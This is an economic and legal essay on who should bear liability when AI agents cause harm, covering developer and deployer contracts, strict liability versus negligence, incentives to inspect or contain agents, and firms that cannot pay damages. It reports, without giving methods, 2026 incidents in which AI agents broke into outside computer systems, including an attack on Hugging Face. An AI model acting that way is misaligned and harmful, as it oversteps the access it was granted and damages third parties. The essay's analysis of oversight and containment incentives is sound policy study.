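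Deployers can seldom get such a promise by asking. Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional that software companies disclaim liability in standard contracts that consumers have little power to negotiate. Courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products in the twentieth century, but those for software have mostly survived. A disclaimer causes underinvestment in safety when the developer offers everyone the same terms and nobody can buy a safer version, but it need not do so if customers can pay extra to have it removed.

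If bargaining fails, the usual advice is to put liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Haykel (2025) argues in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that this is often the developer, which controls the system's design, training data and safety protocols. Gabison and Xian make the related point that users may be unable to tell whether an agent is defective or to change how it works. The case for developer liability is convincing for faults inside the model but weaker for the agent's permissions, because the deployer knows which files and accounts the task requires.

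Making only the developer liable can even produce too much understanding. Suppose the deployer could contain the agent for $1 million by narrowing its permissions. At that price, the 70% inspection isn't worth having. But if the deployer owes nothing and the developer cannot see the permissions, the deployer has no reason to narrow them. The developer would then pay for the inspection and hold back agents that fail it. If holding back an agent costs $4 million in lost usefulness, this comes to $2.78 million on average, when $1 million of containment would have prevented the harm entirely. Similarly, Gabison and Xian expect developers to resist liability because they cannot foresee how customers will use their agents.

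A contract between developer and deployer also leaves out the person whose computers the agent attacks. One of Ball's readers raised this objection to his proposal that AI systems negotiate a risk-sharing contract for each commercial use of an agent. Under the proposal, a developer might offer a florist generous cover and a hospital much less, and would be shielded from tort claims in return. Ball would have the contracts provide for injured outsiders. But two firms that owe an outsider nothing would both save money by agreeing to a small payment, so the law would have to set the minimum. If the law already makes one of the firms pay for the harm in full, they have a reason to bargain over prevention even though the outsider is not a party to the contract.

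The bargain also fails when the deployer cannot pay. A deployer with assets of $10 million would expect to lose only $1 million to lawsuits, so it would neither contain the agent nor pay the developer $1 million to inspect it. Hay and Spier propose charging the user first and making the manufacturer pay whatever the user cannot. Together the two are then liable for the full harm, and the manufacturer has the right incentive to make the product safe. The user still takes too little care, but more than if the manufacturer paid for everything.

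This remedy can backfire when some customers cause more harm than others. A manufacturer that cannot tell them apart raises its price by the average harm they cause. If the safest customers are also the most sensitive to price, they leave first and the dangerous ones remain. Hay and Spier find that in that case it may be better not to hold the manufacturer liable at all. A developer of a closed model could avoid some of this distortion, because it can see some of what each customer does with its agents and charge accordingly.

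### What developers' contracts say

Published contracts put most of the risk on the deployer. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers, the company provides its service "as is" and forbids customers to reverse engineer any part of it. OpenAI promises to cover claims that its services infringe intellectual property, and the customer must cover third-party claims related to applications it builds with OpenAI's models.

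The agreement limits what either side can recover from the other to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The limit does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct, or the promises to cover third parties' claims. A new version took effect in January 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary from May 2026, it keeps the twelve-month limit.

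Under contract terms like those of 2025, making the developer liable to outsiders might change little. If an agent built into a customer's application did $50 million of harm and the victim sued OpenAI, OpenAI could ask the customer to reimburse it. If the victim sued the customer, and the customer had paid OpenAI $200,000 that year, the customer could usually recover no more than that amount from OpenAI, and only by showing that OpenAI owed it something under the contract. In both cases, a deployer that can pay bears nearly all the cost, and containment is the precaution it controls. Large customers may negotiate better terms, and courts do not enforce every such clause.

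OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for the actions that the company's personal agents, called dots, take on their behalf. Users must also supervise the dots, which includes setting "appropriate limits" and reviewing what they do. Supervision, limits and review are all forms of containment. ConductAtlas traces these duties to an update of 30 September.

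Such duties may also help a developer when the user is the victim, because the developer could point to the user's failure to set limits. Haykel counts five American jurisdictions where a victim who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing, and 33 states that bar recovery once the victim's share of the fault reaches half or slightly more. As an example of divided fault, Haykel gives a journalist who had logged OpenAI's Operator agent into a grocery account, after which it spent $31.43 on eggs without permission. A stranger whose computers an agent attacks has usually done nothing comparable.

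Other companies' terms appear to follow the same pattern, though the evidence is thinner. According to March 2025 figures in State of AI, a secondary compilation, 88% of AI vendors limited their own liability and 33% offered to cover intellectual property claims. The compilation also lists Anthropic's 2024–2025 liability limit as the greater of six months' fees or $100.

A developer could share the risk of agents' behaviour through an indemnity like the one OpenAI offers for intellectual property claims. That indemnity covers a risk that depends partly on how OpenAI trained the model, but it lapses if the customer disables or ignores the relevant safety features. An indemnity for break-ins could likewise lapse if the deployer gave the agent more access than the developer recommended. This would give the developer a reason to study the model and leave the deployer with a reason to limit the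 agent's permissions.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the internal numbers, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so the deployer can inspect the model as well as contain it. The developer can test the model before release, but afterwards can't recall the copies, see what they are doing, or stop users from training away the model's restrictions.

Putting liability on the developer works poorly when the developer gives its model away. It charges no access fee that it could raise, so it cannot pass the cost to the people who choose how to use the model. It would have some reason to inspect the model before release, but a stronger reason not to release it.

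Deployers who are liable have a reason to compare containment with understanding, since they can buy both. Some tools for understanding models are already available, including the trained natural language autoencoders that Anthropic published for several open models. But few deployers have the staff to use them, and a deployer that developed a better method would share the benefit with everyone running the same model. In Tsoy's model, businesses that use an open-weight model generally end up with less safety training in total, because no provider supplies training that helps all of them.

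Deployer liability could also affect which models businesses choose. If the developer of a closed model will neither inspect it for a deployer nor accept liability for it, the deployer's best option in the example is to spend $4 million on containment. If the deployer could run the $1 million inspection on an open model, its average cost would be $2.78 million. It would then switch unless the closed model's better performance was worth more than $1.22 million to it.

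## Whether knowing more about an agent makes a firm pay more

A firm that inspects an agent it built or downloaded usually ends up with a record of what it found. Under strict liability, a court can order the firm to pay for a break-in without looking at that record. But the record may still help the victim prove which agent did the damage, lead a jury to award more money, support a criminal charge or drive customers away. Under some strict rules, knowledge also affects whether the firm is liable at all. European product law, for example, excuses defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

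Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits discourage AI developers from investigating their own models and disclosing what they find. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid bad news about their products, and the threat of a lawsuit adds to them. A firm can cite its tests as proof of care, but plaintiffs can use the same tests to show that the model caused the harm and that the firm knew of the risk. Makers of cars and chemicals also answer to regulators who can demand testing, but Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regulation for AI. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would solve part of this problem at most, and would be worse than negligence in one respect.

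### Proving which agent did the damage

Victims have to prove causation under both rules. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, blames this requirement for some of the gaps in knowledge about chemicals. A person who develops cancer decades after using a product cannot sue without scientific evidence that the product causes the disease. The manufacturer is best placed to do the research, but it can generally avoid liability by doing none, and any long-term danger it discovers becomes evidence for plaintiffs. Even an exemplary testing programme does not reliably protect a manufacturer in court. When Wagner wrote, no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce.

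That figure doesn't show how much of the lack of testing was due to liability. Wagner holds the law only partly responsible, alongside failures of markets and regulation. Some questions are also too expensive for anyone to answer. Showing with confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million would take about six million rodents.

Wagner notes that manufacturers may gain less from ignorance when a harm appears immediately or is distinctive enough to point to one product. A break-in happens immediately and may leave traces of the agent responsible, but Anthropic's review showed that victims do not always notice it.

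Suppose that victims in the worked example can trace the harm to the firm only one time in four, unless the firm's own records help them. A firm that releases every agent without an inspection then expects to pay only $1.25 million per agent, so it stops spending $4 million on containment. If it bought the 70% inspection, and the resulting records allowed every victim to prove the case, it would expect to pay $1.78 million per agent, with $0.28 million going to containment after alarms and $1.5 million to missed hazards. Because this is more than $1.25 million, a strictly liable firm would refuse the inspection even if it were free, although the inspection would save society $3.22 million per agent.

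Under negligence, the same firm might buy the inspection. If the court agreed that releasing an agent after a clear result was reasonable, the firm would pay only the $0.28 million for containment, and the inspection would be worth $0.97 million to it. This difference is the basis of Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability, under which evidence of causation costs a firm more because the firm cannot defend itself by showing that it took care.

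Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how to release a model that criminals could use for hacking. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer's logs may connect it to an attack. If anyone can download the model, victims will struggle to show that the attacker used that one. The riskier release therefore also makes attacks harder to trace to the developer. A negligence rule discourages that release, because a court may find it careless to choose the riskier option without a good reason.

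This counterweight can matter even when nobody can prove a connection between the developer and the attack, because judges often relax the proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In a 1998 case about a patient whose prescription told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, Judge Guido Calabresi held that a jury may infer causation when a negligent act makes a certain kind of accident more likely and that accident then happens. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain didn't try to rescue a crewman who had gone overboard hours earlier. The court awarded full damages, although nobody could show that a search would have saved him. A court might likewise be more willing to believe the victim if the developer kept no logs and ran no tests. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness and so loses this help, at least officially.

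The problem of causation discourages firms from keeping and searching logs more than it discourages interpretability. Logs can show what an agent did and to whom. An interpretability report that an agent tends to attack other computers makes it more plausible that the agent carried out a particular attack, but it rarely identifies the attacker.

### What plaintiffs can demand to see

Before an American trial, each side can demand relevant records from the other and question witnesses under oath. In *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), Jacob and Shapira point out that the liability rule affects which records are relevant. In a negligence case, the plaintiff can ask what the firm knew, when it knew, whether it could have prevented the harm, and how its conduct compares with its competitors'. In a strict liability case, the main questions are what damage occurred and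 whether the defendant caused it, so a firm can more easily refuse to hand over its internal discussions. Lando adds in *Two Advantages of the Negligence Rule* that strict liability gives victims little incentive to bring forward information about what the injurer did.

A firm that expected only strict liability claims would therefore have less to fear from writing down what it learned. But plaintiffs can sometimes sue for negligence and strict liability together, and then the firm's internal records matter again. Plaintiffs also look for misconduct because it can increase the award. Ramakrishnan cites lawsuits by families who say that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged a relative's suicide. Several allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week and overruled staff who wanted more time.

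OpenAI answered one of these suits by saying that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed. Test records can therefore help either side in a negligence case, and a firm without any is in a weak position. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can already influence such cases, because American courts consider what practice is reasonable, not merely what is common. A firm that skipped the tests in such a standard would struggle to show that it had been careful. A pure strict liability rule makes damaging records less of a risk to the firm, but it also removes this reason to keep thorough test records.

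### Extra damages for what the firm knew

American juries can award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a defendant consciously disregarded a serious risk, even in strict liability cases. Jacob and Shapira note that plaintiffs seeking punitive damages for a defective product look for signs that the manufacturer knew of the danger and failed to act. This incentive for firms to stay ignorant therefore largely remains under strict liability, although a firm's knowledge does not also help determine whether it owes anything, as it does under negligence.

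Suppose a jury in the worked example doubles the damages whenever the inspection missed a hazardous agent, because the records show the firm knew some risk remained. Missed hazards then cost an average of $3 million per agent instead of $1.5 million, and the value of the 70% inspection falls from $2.22 million to $0.72 million. If the jury awards two and a half times the harm, the inspection is worth nothing. This penalty for knowledge leads the firm back to containing every agent, which prevents the harm and therefore any trial at which its records could be used against it.

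Juries could avoid this result by doubling the damages only when a firm released an agent despite an alarm. The inspection would then keep its full value, because this firm contains every agent that triggers an alarm. But jurors might not make that distinction.

In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), Viscusi tested how people eligible for jury service react when a company has weighed the cost of safety against lives. He summarises the results in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015). The 489 respondents read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million on a different electrical system, but did not. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, so the respondents decided only on punitive damages. Each group read a different version of the case.

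When the company had done no analysis, 85% of participants favoured punitive damages, and the median award was $1 million. When it had compared the cost with the lives at stake, valuing each life at $800,000, participants were about equally likely to punish it, but the median award rose to $3.5 million. When it had valued each life at $3 million, as federal safety regulators then did, the median award was $10 million. By the regulators' method, the company was right not to make the safety change, because it would have cost $4 million per life saved. Viscusi suggests that jurors anchored on the company's figure and felt they had to exceed it to make the company value safety more.

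In a follow-up with 206 people, the company explained that similar studies had led it to make other safety improvements. This reduced the share favouring punishment to 76% and the median award to $1 million, the same as for a company that had done no analysis. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a published comment on the experiment, MacCoun found the hostility to such analyses unsurprising after the Ford Pinto controversy. Ford had rejected, on cost-benefit grounds, a safety change that would have cost $11 per car.

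Real juries have also reacted strongly. In a 1973 memo, an engineer calculated that preventing fuel-fed fires was worth $2.20 per new car to General Motors. Plaintiffs later used the memo in a case about six people severely burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, and argued that GM could have moved the fuel tank for $8.59 per car. In 1999 the jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the judge cut to about $1.1 billion. But the memo valued a life at only $200,000. Viscusi calculates that with a more realistic figure, moving the tank would have been worth about $77 per car, so the case does not show that juries punish sound analysis.

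Viscusi thinks such verdicts led carmakers to stop analysing safety. In 2014, GM recalled cars over an ignition defect linked to 13 deaths. A 315-page investigative report mentioned no safety study of the switch, and GM had told officials to avoid the word "defect". This fits Viscusi's explanation, but a badly run company might have behaved the same way without any fear of juries. Ignorance was still expensive for GM, whose recalls that year covered 29 million vehicles.

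The mock jurors answered a survey on their own, without hearing witnesses or deliberating. Vidmar, in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, argues that the wider research on punitive damages overreaches. Judges can also reduce awards, and Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found a sample of state judges less prone to errors about risk than the mock jurors. The experiment is hard to apply to AI mainly because the carmaker had turned down a safety improvement in every version, so the results do not show how jurors would treat a firm that looked for danger and acted on what it found. They apply more directly to a firm that releases an agent with a 3.2% chance of being hazardous because containment would cost more than the expected harm.

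Awarding punitive damages for near misses would give firms more reason to stay ignorant, because a firm's own records would often be the only evidence of a near miss.

### Prosecution and self-policing

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and strict civil liability doesn't change that. The main American law against computer intrusion, for example, punishes people who intentionally gain access without permission. If a firm knew that its agents would break into other systems and ran them anyway, records of that knowledge would help a prosecutor whether or not civil liability is strict. Deliberate ignorance offers limited protection, because American courts can treat a defendant who believes that a fact is probably true, and takes steps to avoid confirming it, as if he knew it. A firm that suspected a problem and stopped looking therefore faces a greater risk of criminal liability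 than one that never suspected it.

American federal law also makes companies liable for many crimes that employees commit at work, however well the company supervised them. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen showed in 1994 that this strict liability can deter a company from policing itself, because monitoring prevents some crimes but also uncovers others for which the company must pay.

Suppose employees commit ten offences a year, prosecutors learn of a fifth of them, and the company pays a $10 million fine for each one they learn of. The company expects to pay $20 million a year. If monitoring prevented three offences but led prosecutors to 60% of the other seven, the company would expect to pay $42 million. Doubling the fine would make monitoring even less attractive, because the extra amount the company expects to pay would rise from $22 million to $44 million.

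Strict civil liability creates the same problem for a firm that searches its records for past intrusions, as Anthropic did. Inspecting an agent before release avoids the problem because the agent has not yet harmed anyone. Arlen's argument therefore matters most for research into what agents have already done.

A negligence rule weakens this deterrent if courts count monitoring as part of reasonable care, because a firm that monitors well may then owe nothing for the incidents it uncovers. Lower penalties can have a similar effect under strict criminal liability. Since 1991, federal sentencing guidelines have reduced fines for companies that have effective compliance programmes or report their own offences.

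### What customers and the public learn

During the 1990s, some doctors' organisations lobbied governments to replace negligence with strict liability for medical malpractice, which would have made it easier for patients to win. Jacob and Shapira attribute this to the doctors' concern for their reputations. Insurance pays most malpractice damages, but it cannot repair a doctor's reputation after a court has found the treatment substandard. Jacob and Shapira cite a study of obstetricians who, after a finding of negligence, treated fewer privately insured patients and more patients on government programmes, which pay less.

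Jacob and Shapira consider this kind of information a public benefit of negligence suits. In their example, parents sued the makers of unsafe cribs and car seats. The cases settled, but the *Chicago Tribune* used photographs and testimony from them to expose the manufacturers. A negligence suit over an AI agent could similarly show customers whether an intrusion was bad luck or the result of poor practice. Less of that information would come out under strict liability, so customers would have to judge firms mainly by how many incidents they had caused. Jacob and Shapira warn that under such a rule the best surgeons would avoid the most vulnerable patients. A reputable AI firm might likewise turn away risky but deserving customers.

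According to *Informational Properties of Liability Regimes*, a formal analysis of this argument, outsiders learn more from findings of fault only if the evidence about the defendant's conduct is good enough, and poor evidence can add noise. This is a concern for interpretability because nobody yet knows how many hidden dangers the available tests would catch.

If negligence suits are good at exposing what firms knew, they also give firms a stronger reason not to find out, or not to write down what they find. Jacob and Shapira's argument for negligence therefore supports Ramakrishnan's worry about investigation. Strict liability may lead firms to investigate more while the public learns less from each lawsuit. But ignorance does not always protect a firm's reputation under negligence, because plaintiffs can also embarrass the firm by showing that it failed to test.

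OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed intrusions in 2026, even though they could have faced negligence suits. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* counts four cases disclosed by Anthropic and cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour. Ramakrishnan warns against treating AI companies as purely self-interested. But these disclosures are weak evidence about liability, because nobody can observe what the companies would have disclosed under a different rule. After OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face, other companies may also have disclosed their incidents because they feared that someone else would expose them.

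### Keeping safety research out of court

A legal privilege keeps certain records out of evidence even if they are relevant. If a privilege covered the inspection records in the worked example, jurors could not double the damages because of them, and the 70% inspection would again be worth $2.22 million.

Aviation and medicine offer precedents for limiting how safety reports can be used against those who make them. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA. The aviation regulator does not use these reports to punish them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes, and it can waive penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. In medicine, a 2005 federal law lets hospitals send analyses of errors to patient safety organisations without having to disclose them to plaintiffs. It does not protect patients'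 ordinary medical records. Both schemes make it easier to report mistakes, but it is hard to tell how much the legal protection has improved safety.

A privilege harms victims more under negligence than under strict liability. In a negligence case, it could hide the evidence that the firm was careless, so the victim might recover nothing. Under strict liability, the victim's main loss would be the chance of punitive damages, as long as the privilege did not cover the logs needed to prove causation. The medical law similarly protects a hospital's analysis but not the patient's chart.

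Viscusi (2015) proposes a narrower protection for companies that analyse risks by the government's methods. If the analysis showed that a safety measure was not worth its cost, the company could use the analysis in its defence, but the plaintiff could not introduce it separately. The company would lose this protection if it rejected a measure that the analysis favoured. For AI agents, a similar rule would protect a firm that released an agent after its analysis found no problem, but not one that ignored a warning. Victims would still be at a disadvantage, because the firm could decide which favourable studies the jury saw. Firms would also be tempted to label ordinary business documents as safety research.

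### Penalties for not investigating

In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), Wagner argues that tort law should make companies disclose what they know and rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know. Ramakrishnan suggests penalties that legislatures could consider. A developer might owe extra damages if it failed to discover and disclose an incident or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. Its directors might have to pay personally after a catastrophe.

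A penalty for failing to disclose a harm would have to be large. If victims trace only one harm in four to the firm, as in the basic model, the award for an undisclosed $50 million harm would have to reach $200 million to remove the firm's gain from hiding it. Victims would be no worse off under this rule unless the firm ran out of money, and more of them would find out whom to sue.

Penalties for failing to inspect an agent work only if the firm would otherwise release it uninspected. If containment costs $4 million, doubling the damages for uninspected agents leaves the value of the 70% inspection at $2.22 million, because a firm that contains every agent never pays the penalty. If containment costs $6 million, the firm would release its agents uninspected at an expected cost of $5 million each. Doubling the damages raises that cost to $10 million, so the firm would contain them instead.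 This raises the value of the inspection from $3.08 million to $4.08 million. If the inspection cost more than $4.08 million, the penalty would only make the firm contain agents it would otherwise have released.

Ramakrishnan doubts that penalties after a harm can fully correct the incentives, and wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks beforehand. Drug regulators already require clinical trials before a company can sell a new medicine. Compulsory testing stops firms from choosing to remain ignorant, but it wastes money when containment is so cheap that a firm would contain every agent whatever the test showed. The law could limit the requirement to agents that a firm wants to release without containment.

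Mandatory testing would not reduce what victims recover under strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that passed the required test could argue that it had been careful, and its victims might receive nothing even if the test had missed the danger.

### Outside assessors

Outside assessors can find problems that a developer would rather not look for, without waiting for a lawsuit. METR and Redwood Research, for example, supplied the estimates of how many agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. But Ramakrishnan notes that such organisations generally depend on developers for access and so have a strong incentive not to offend them. Many of their experts used to work for the developers, and some probably still own shares. Academic researchers also need the industry's goodwill. These ties may make it hard for victims to find qualified witnesses willing to testify against a developer.

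A legal right of access would make assessors less dependent on developers' goodwill, although it would not remove their financial ties. Victims would also need to see some of the results, because they might otherwise never learn that an agent had harmed them. But developers would have more reason to obstruct the assessors if every report were public and usable in court. The law could require assessors to publish the facts of each incident, including whose systems the agent entered, while keeping their opinions of the developer's research out of civil trials. Victims could then still prove their cases under strict liability, but under negligence they might lose the best available evidence of whether the developer had been careful.

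## When the harm is larger than the firm can pay

The worked example has mostly assumed that the firm can pay whatever damages a court awards. Many firms can't, and such firms are called judgment-proof. If a hazardous agent does $50 million of harm and the firm behind it has $30 million, the victims collect at most $30 million, and the owners lose no more than they would in a $30 million accident.

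Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that an injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly as he would one that makes him liable for $30,000. Under strict liability he therefore takes too little care, and if he has few enough assets he takes none. He may also start activities that he should leave alone. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, because it can lose no more than $100 million.

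Every AI firm is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages, above some size of harm. A small business that rents an agent might be unable to pay for one bad break-in. The largest developers could pay for the known damage from the 2026 incidents, but not for a catastrophe. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says liability insurance tends to top out at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at $10 million, so $10 billion would cover about 1,000 deaths.

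### Which precaution the firm drops first

With assets of $30 million, the firm in the worked example has a 10% chance of losing everything if it releases the agent, an expected loss of $3 million. Containment costs $4 million, so the firm no longer contains the agent. Expected harm rises from zero to $5 million, and $2 million of that falls on victims without compensation.

The 70% inspection is still worth buying. If the firm relies on it, the firm loses on average $0.28 million to containment after alarms and $0.9 million to missed hazards (a 3% chance of losing $30 million). The total is $1.18 million, so the inspection saves the firm $1.82 million. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of assets.

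| Firm's assets | Choice without an inspection | Value of a 70% inspection to the firm | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50m or more | Contain | $2.22m | $2.22m |
| $45m | Contain | $2.37m | $2.22m |
| $30m | Release | $1.82m | $3.22m |
| $20m | Release | $1.12m | $3.22m |
| $10m | Release | $0.42m | $3.22m |
| $4m or less | Release | Nothing | Nothing |

Containing ten agents at $4 million each to stop one hazardous agent costs $40 million. A firm with less than that to lose won't do it. After an alarm, the firm knows that the agent is hazardous, so spending $4 million to contain it protects everything the firm owns. The firm will act on alarms as long as it has more than $4 million to lose. In this example, a firm with shrinking assets would stop containing every agent long before it stopped using inspections.

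Limited assets also make weak inspections useful. The inspection that catches only 20% of hazardous agents is worth nothing to a firm that can pay in full, but it is worth $0.52 million to the firm with $30 million, which would otherwise release every agent.

But the inspection costs money. If the price is $2 million, a firm that could pay the full damages would buy it. The firm with $30 million would refuse it and release every agent unexamined, even though society would gain $1.22 million from the purchase. A firm with few assets therefore also underspends on understanding, though less severely.

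The firm may also trust an inspection too readily. Suppose containment costs $1 million and the firm has $20 million. Relying on the 70% inspection costs the firm $0.67 million on average, less than containing every agent, so it would switch if the inspection's price were low enough. A firm that could pay for all the harm would keep containing every agent, but this one pays only $20 million of the $50 million of harm from each missed hazard. If it switched, society's costs would rise from $1 million to $1.57 million.

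### Making accidents rarer or making them smaller

In the worked example, both precautions lower the chance of a harm whose size is fixed. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, show that the effect of limited assets depends on this assumption. An airline pilot's care makes crashes less likely but no less severe. Lifeboats save lives in a shipwreck but don't make one less likely. Driving more slowly makes accidents both less likely and less severe.

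When a precaution only makes accidents rarer, a firm with fewer assets buys less of it. When a precaution only makes accidents smaller, the firm buys either the socially best amount or none. If the remaining harm would still exceed the firm's assets, the firm loses everything with or without the precaution, so the money is wasted from its point of view. Let t be the firm's assets, p the chance of an accident, x the cost of the precaution and h the harm that remains with the precaution in place. The firm buys the precaution only if

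t ≥ h + x/p.

Suppose a firm can limit how many outside computers its agent may contact. The limit costs $2 million in lost usefulness and cuts the harm from an accident from $50 million to $10 million. If the chance of an accident is 10%, the limit reduces expected harm by $4 million, but the firm will adopt it only if its assets are at least $30 million (10 + 2/0.1). A cheaper limit that cost $100,000 and cut the harm from $50 million to $35 million would reduce expected harm by $1.5 million. A firm with $30 million would gain nothing from it, because an accident would take all its assets either way.

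Skimping on lifeboats can lead a shipowner to overspend on navigation equipment, a result that Dari Mattiacci and de Geest call intriguing. The agent example shows how this happens. A firm with $25 million rejects the $2 million limit but pays $200,000 for a test that lowers the chance of an accident from 10% to 9%. Without the limit, an accident would take all $25 million, so the test saves the firm $250,000 on average. With the limit, an accident would cost $10 million and the test would save only $100,000, which is less than its price. It would be better for society if the firm adopted the limit and skipped the test.

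AI precautions can make accidents rarer, smaller or both. A sandbox makes break-ins rarer if it holds. Splitting a network into sealed compartments, capping what an agent can spend, keeping backups and restricting how many copies run at once make accidents smaller. Removing an agent's skill at writing attack code probably does both, since the agent would succeed less often and get less far. An interpretability test before release makes accidents rarer, because the firm holds back some of the agents that would have caused them. A monitor that read a running agent's internal activity and stopped it partway through an attack would also make accidents smaller, but most measures that limit damage are forms of containment. A judgment-proof firm is most likely to completely abandon the measures that limit damage.

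### Whether negligence works better near bankruptcy

In Ramakrishnan's argument against strict liability, a developer with less than a trillion dollars can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of a trillion dollars of damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of five trillion. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, in which case it would survive.

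Shavell had found the same advantage in 1986. Under strict liability, care only makes the injurer less likely to have to pay, whereas under negligence enough care removes the liability altogether. Suppose containment costs $2 million and lowers the chance of the $50 million harm from 10% to 4%. A strictly liable firm with $30 million expects to pay $3.2 million if it contains the agent ($2 million plus 4% of $30 million) and $3 million if it doesn't, so it releases the agent. Under negligence, the firm contains the agent because it then pays only the $2 million for containment.

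The advantage depends on some danger remaining after the firm has been careful. In the original example, containment costs $4 million and always works. Under either rule, a firm with $30 million would rather accept an expected loss of $3 million than pay for containment.

Ramakrishnan's argument also requires that the firm respond to rational incentives and expect courts to give it credit for reducing the risk. Ramakrishnan thinks these conditions are most plausible for sophisticated companies, where the chief lawyer could tell the leadership that following best practice offers some protection against ruin. Under strict liability the lawyer could not say this, and more decisions would fall to businesspeople and programmers.

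In a second example from Ramakrishnan's article, a developer with $5 billion faces a 2% chance of doing $200 billion of harm. It can lower that chance to 1% for $10 million, to 0.5% for $50 million, or to 0.1% for $200 million. The $200 million programme is best for society because it reduces expected harm by $3.8 billion. A strictly liable firm would choose the $10 million one, for a total expected cost of $60 million. If courts treated the $50 million programme as reasonable care, a negligence rule would get the firm to adopt it, because spending $50 million to avoid liability is cheaper than an expected cost of $60 million. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the $200 million programme. But a firm that took no precautions would expect to lose only 2% of its $5 billion, or $100 million, so no rule that relies on damages could make it worth spending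 $200 million, unless its owners would pay far more than the expected loss to avoid ruin.

Economists have also questioned the general claim because Shavell's model treats care as effort, which doesn't reduce the money available to victims. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, strict liability can lead to more care than negligence if care costs money. Under strict liability, a firm with a 10% chance of losing everything gives up only 90 cents on average for each dollar it spends on precautions, because one time in ten the victims would have taken that dollar anyway. Under negligence, a careful firm gives up the whole dollar because it wouldn't owe the victims anything. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, likewise find that negligence may produce less care. Containing an agent mostly costs money, so this objection applies, though it matters little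 when the chance of ruin is 1%.

### What firms in other industries have done

A firm can reduce the assets it exposes to liability by moving dangerous work into a company that owns very little. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this in industries whose workers develop diseases years after exposure. Their regressions linked the growth in liability for such diseases between 1967 and 1980 to substantial changes in the number of small American corporations entering risky sectors, which suggests that large firms were shedding hazardous tasks. But higher liability can attract small firms for other reasons, so their entry alone doesn't prove that anyone was hiding assets. These diseases also take so long to appear that a company can close first, whereas a break-in by an AI agent usually comes to light sooner.

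*Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared American states that, at different times, made polluters strictly liable for toxic releases. Strict liability reduced the number and severity of releases. Small firms, partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, but the number of small firms did not necessarily grow.

The best evidence on precautions comes from a 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, which made it harder to hold a parent company liable for the cleanup costs of an insolvent subsidiary. Some regional courts had already applied a similarly narrow rule, so the decision changed the law in only part of the country. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions, using a sample of 6,953 parent companies. Where parents gained protection, toxic ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% over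 five years relative to the other plants. Production did not rise, but the plants cut pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production processes by 15% to 17%. Changes to operating practices, such as better record keeping, did not decline. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries close to insolvency, as Shavell's theory predicts.

Akey and Appel measured emissions from lawful industrial production, so their percentages are a poor guide to how much an AI firm would cut. The direction of the effect is more useful, because an AI developer could also put a risky agent in a thinly funded subsidiary. Contracts that leave deployers to pay for accidents can have the same effect when the deployer is small. Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each extra layer of companies was associated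 with a 39% increase in toxic emissions, although this correlation can't show that the layers caused the pollution.

Old oil and gas wells need plugging, which typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, and an owner can pass on that liability by selling the well. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023 in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (2026), and found that low-revenue wells tend to pass to low-revenue firms. NBER's summary of the paper, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that non-producing wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later. Some of these sales had an innocent purpose, since small firms with lower costs can keep a poor well running for longer.

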